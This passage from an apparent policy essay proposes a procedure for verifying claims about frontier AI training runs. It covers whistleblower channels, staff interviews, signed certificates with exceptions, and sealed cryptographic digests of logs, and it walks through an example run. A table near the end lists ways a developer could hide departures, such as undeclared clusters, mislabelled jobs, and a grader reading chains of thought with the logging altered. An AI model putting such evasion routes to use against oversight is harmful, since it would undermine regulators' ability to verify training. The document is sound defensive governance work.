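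Whistleblower protection should extend to contractors and outside evaluators, who see much of the work but are mostly left out of California's law. Developers can reasonably object that these people work for several competitors and could carry secrets between them. Protecting only reports made to the regulator would address most of that concern. Extending rewards to evaluators, however, might lead some to hold back findings that belong in the audit in the hope of winning a large award. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need the same rewards, since they already have reasons to look for violations.

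None of this is much use unless someone at the office can understand a report about a grader. Beri and Baker recommend adequate staff and funding, anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have reasonable cause. The platform should let staff send questions to the person reporting, which nobody could do with the anonymous forum post about Llama 4. People who can read a grader's configuration are expensive to hire, and some will hope to work for a developer later. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a dozen good engineers could probably handle the technical reports.

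### Interviews, signatures and logs

Choosing the right people to interview matters more than interviewing many. Suppose 400 people worked on a run, 40 of them on reinforcement learning, and two of those 40 know that a grader read the chain of thought. If the reviewer interviews 20 people chosen at random from all 400, the chance of reaching at least one of the two is about 10%. If the reviewer instead interviews ten people chosen at random from the 40, the chance is about 44%.

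An employee who is asked directly also has to lie to hide a departure from the plan, which is harder than staying silent. If each of the two employees who know about the departure would answer truthfully half the time, ten interviews would have about a 24% chance of revealing it. The chance that either would volunteer it is about 10%, at the 5% rate assumed earlier. Nobody has measured how often staff would tell the truth, and a company will rehearse its employees. The reviewer can make rehearsal less useful by asking several people separately about the same small facts. Interviews take up working time and will frighten some innocent people, which is a reason to keep them short and routine.

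The person who ran a stage is usually a better-informed signer than the head of the department. But junior staff have the least power to refuse to sign, and once they have signed something false, they have a new reason to keep quiet. The reviewer should therefore let signers correct their statements without penalty until it announces which claims it will check.

Each signer should also have to list exceptions. This gives an honest engineer an obvious place to admit a fault, and makes it a false statement to leave out a known departure from the plan. However, people may list hundreds of trivial exceptions, or none if earlier admissions led to long investigations. A reviewer should worry more about a six-month run by 400 people with no exceptions than about one with five.

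The reviewer can check these statements only if the records still exist, so the developer should have to keep its job scheduler records, its lists of training files and the text that each grader received. It can also send the reviewer a digest of each day's records, which Harack and colleagues call a cryptographic commitment. The digest doesn't reveal the records, but it won't match them if anyone edits them later. If the digest is suitably structured, the developer can reveal a few entries for checking and keep the rest private. Storage shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since fifty million reinforcement learning episodes of 20,000 tokens each come to about four terabytes of text, which fits on one hard drive. Theft is a more serious worry, so the records should stay with the developer.

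A developer should promptly tell the reviewer when someone who was due to sign resigns, moves to another job or refuses. Otherwise, it could replace a reluctant signer with a more compliant one without the reviewer knowing. American listed companies already have to announce when their auditor leaves. AI researchers change jobs so often that most of these notices would not indicate a problem, so the reviewer should treat them only as a reason to offer the person a private conversation.

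### The procedure applied to the example run

Before the run starts on 3 February, the developer names the people who will sign for each stage. From that day, it sends the reviewer a digest of its records every evening.

In early August, the stage leads sign the model certificate's three statements about compute, virology papers and graders, and the chief technology officer signs the whole certificate. The only exception they list is that the grader for spreadsheet tasks read the chain of thought in June.

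The reviewer then interviews ten people from reinforcement learning and five each from data and infrastructure. Suppose one engineer remembers that in May they fixed the same fault in a grader for science problems. The signed list doesn't include it, so the reviewer asks for that grader's inputs. The engineer doesn't have to accuse anyone or know what the lead signed.

Next, the reviewer picks one of the three main claims at random for a technical check. To check the compute total, it would compare the scheduler records with invoices. To check the data, it would search the training files and eventually replay a sample of updates. To check the graders, an inspector would open 1,000 random inputs at the developer's office. If an undisclosed fault had exposed 0.2% of all episodes, the sample would have an 86% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If the fault had exposed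 0.01%, the chance would be 10%. Since the reviewer would check the grader claim only one time in three, the overall chance of catching the larger fault this way is 29%. A reviewer with enough staff should check all three claims.

In September, an anonymous tipster alleges that the developer ran a fine-tuning job on virology papers in the second week of March. The reviewer opens the sealed records for that week and for two other weeks chosen at random. It also opens random weeks in runs that nobody has reported, so the request doesn't prove there was a tip. If the records show the job, the data lead's statement is false. If the records are missing or don't match the digest, the developer has violated its approval whether or not it ran the job.

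| Departure | What would probably reveal it | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The run exceeds the compute cap on declared clusters | Scheduler records and invoices | The reviewer checks another claim, and staff don't know the cap |
| The team runs an extra stage on an undeclared cluster | A tip or an interview | Few people know, and the sealed records don't cover that cluster |
| The data filter fails unnoticed | A search of the training files | The papers come from sources that aren't on the list |
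| A manager orders a virology stage on a declared cluster | Sealed records, a tip or an interview | Staff mislabel the job and its files from the start, and nobody talks |
| A grader reads chains of thought by accident | The lead's own scan or the reviewer's sample | The fault is very rare |
| A grader reads them on a manager's orders, and the logging software removes them from the record | One of the few engineers who know | All of them keep quiet |

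The departure in the last row would defeat the seal, because a digest shows only that nobody has changed a record since the developer made it. A record that was false from the start would pass every later check. But somebody has to alter the logging software, which adds a witness to a secret that might otherwise have stayed between two people. Baker and colleagues expect the same of technical verification in general, since evading it takes people who could report the attempt. The sealed records also make a report easier to confirm, so an engineer who speaks up doesn't have to rely on her word alone.

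### Objections to the procedure

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, computing for the example run would cost about $650 million, so even a $2 million review would add only 0.3%. Delay could cost far more if a finished model is held back until staff have been interviewed. The reviewer can avoid most of that delay by interviewing staff and opening sealed records during the run, leaving only the last stages for August.

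Developers will also worry about their secrets. An office that collected the training records of every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. In this procedure, the office holds digests, signed statements and interview notes, while inspectors read the records on the developer's premises. Some risk remains, because an inspector who has seen how one company trains its graders may later work for another. Regulators can restrict such moves for a time, but the inspector may still remember the details when the restriction ends.

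Rewards and anonymity will attract some false tips, including some meant to delay a release. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage to compliance unless they lead to fines. If that happened often, companies would expect to be fined whatever they did and would have less reason to follow the rules. An innocent developer can answer a false tip about a particular week by unsealing that week's records and showing what ran, but it can't so easily refute a claim about a secret cluster. A tip should therefore lead to an inspection, but it should delay a release only if the reviewer finds evidence to support it.

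A culture of defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. Lawyers may draft every answer, and stage leads may list 300 exceptions so that nobody can accuse them of hiding one. The reviewer can ask each lead to begin with a one-page explanation of the exceptions that might have changed the approval. Interviewers can then ask engineers which faults worried them most. If those faults aren't on the first page, the list was written to protect its author. These checks make padding less useful, though they won't stop all of it.

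The most troubling possibility is that governments accept the certificate and stop paying for better technical checks. Beri and Baker warn that companies could similarly use a very generous whistleblower programme as an argument against audits. The procedure reduces this risk a little because many technical methods also need sealed logs and access to training files. A regulator could reduce it further by requiring every certificate to list the claims nobody has checked technically, and by setting a date for each claim after which a signature alone is not enough. That date could come soon for the compute total, but for the grader rule the regulator would first have to fund trials of hardware that can record what a grader received.
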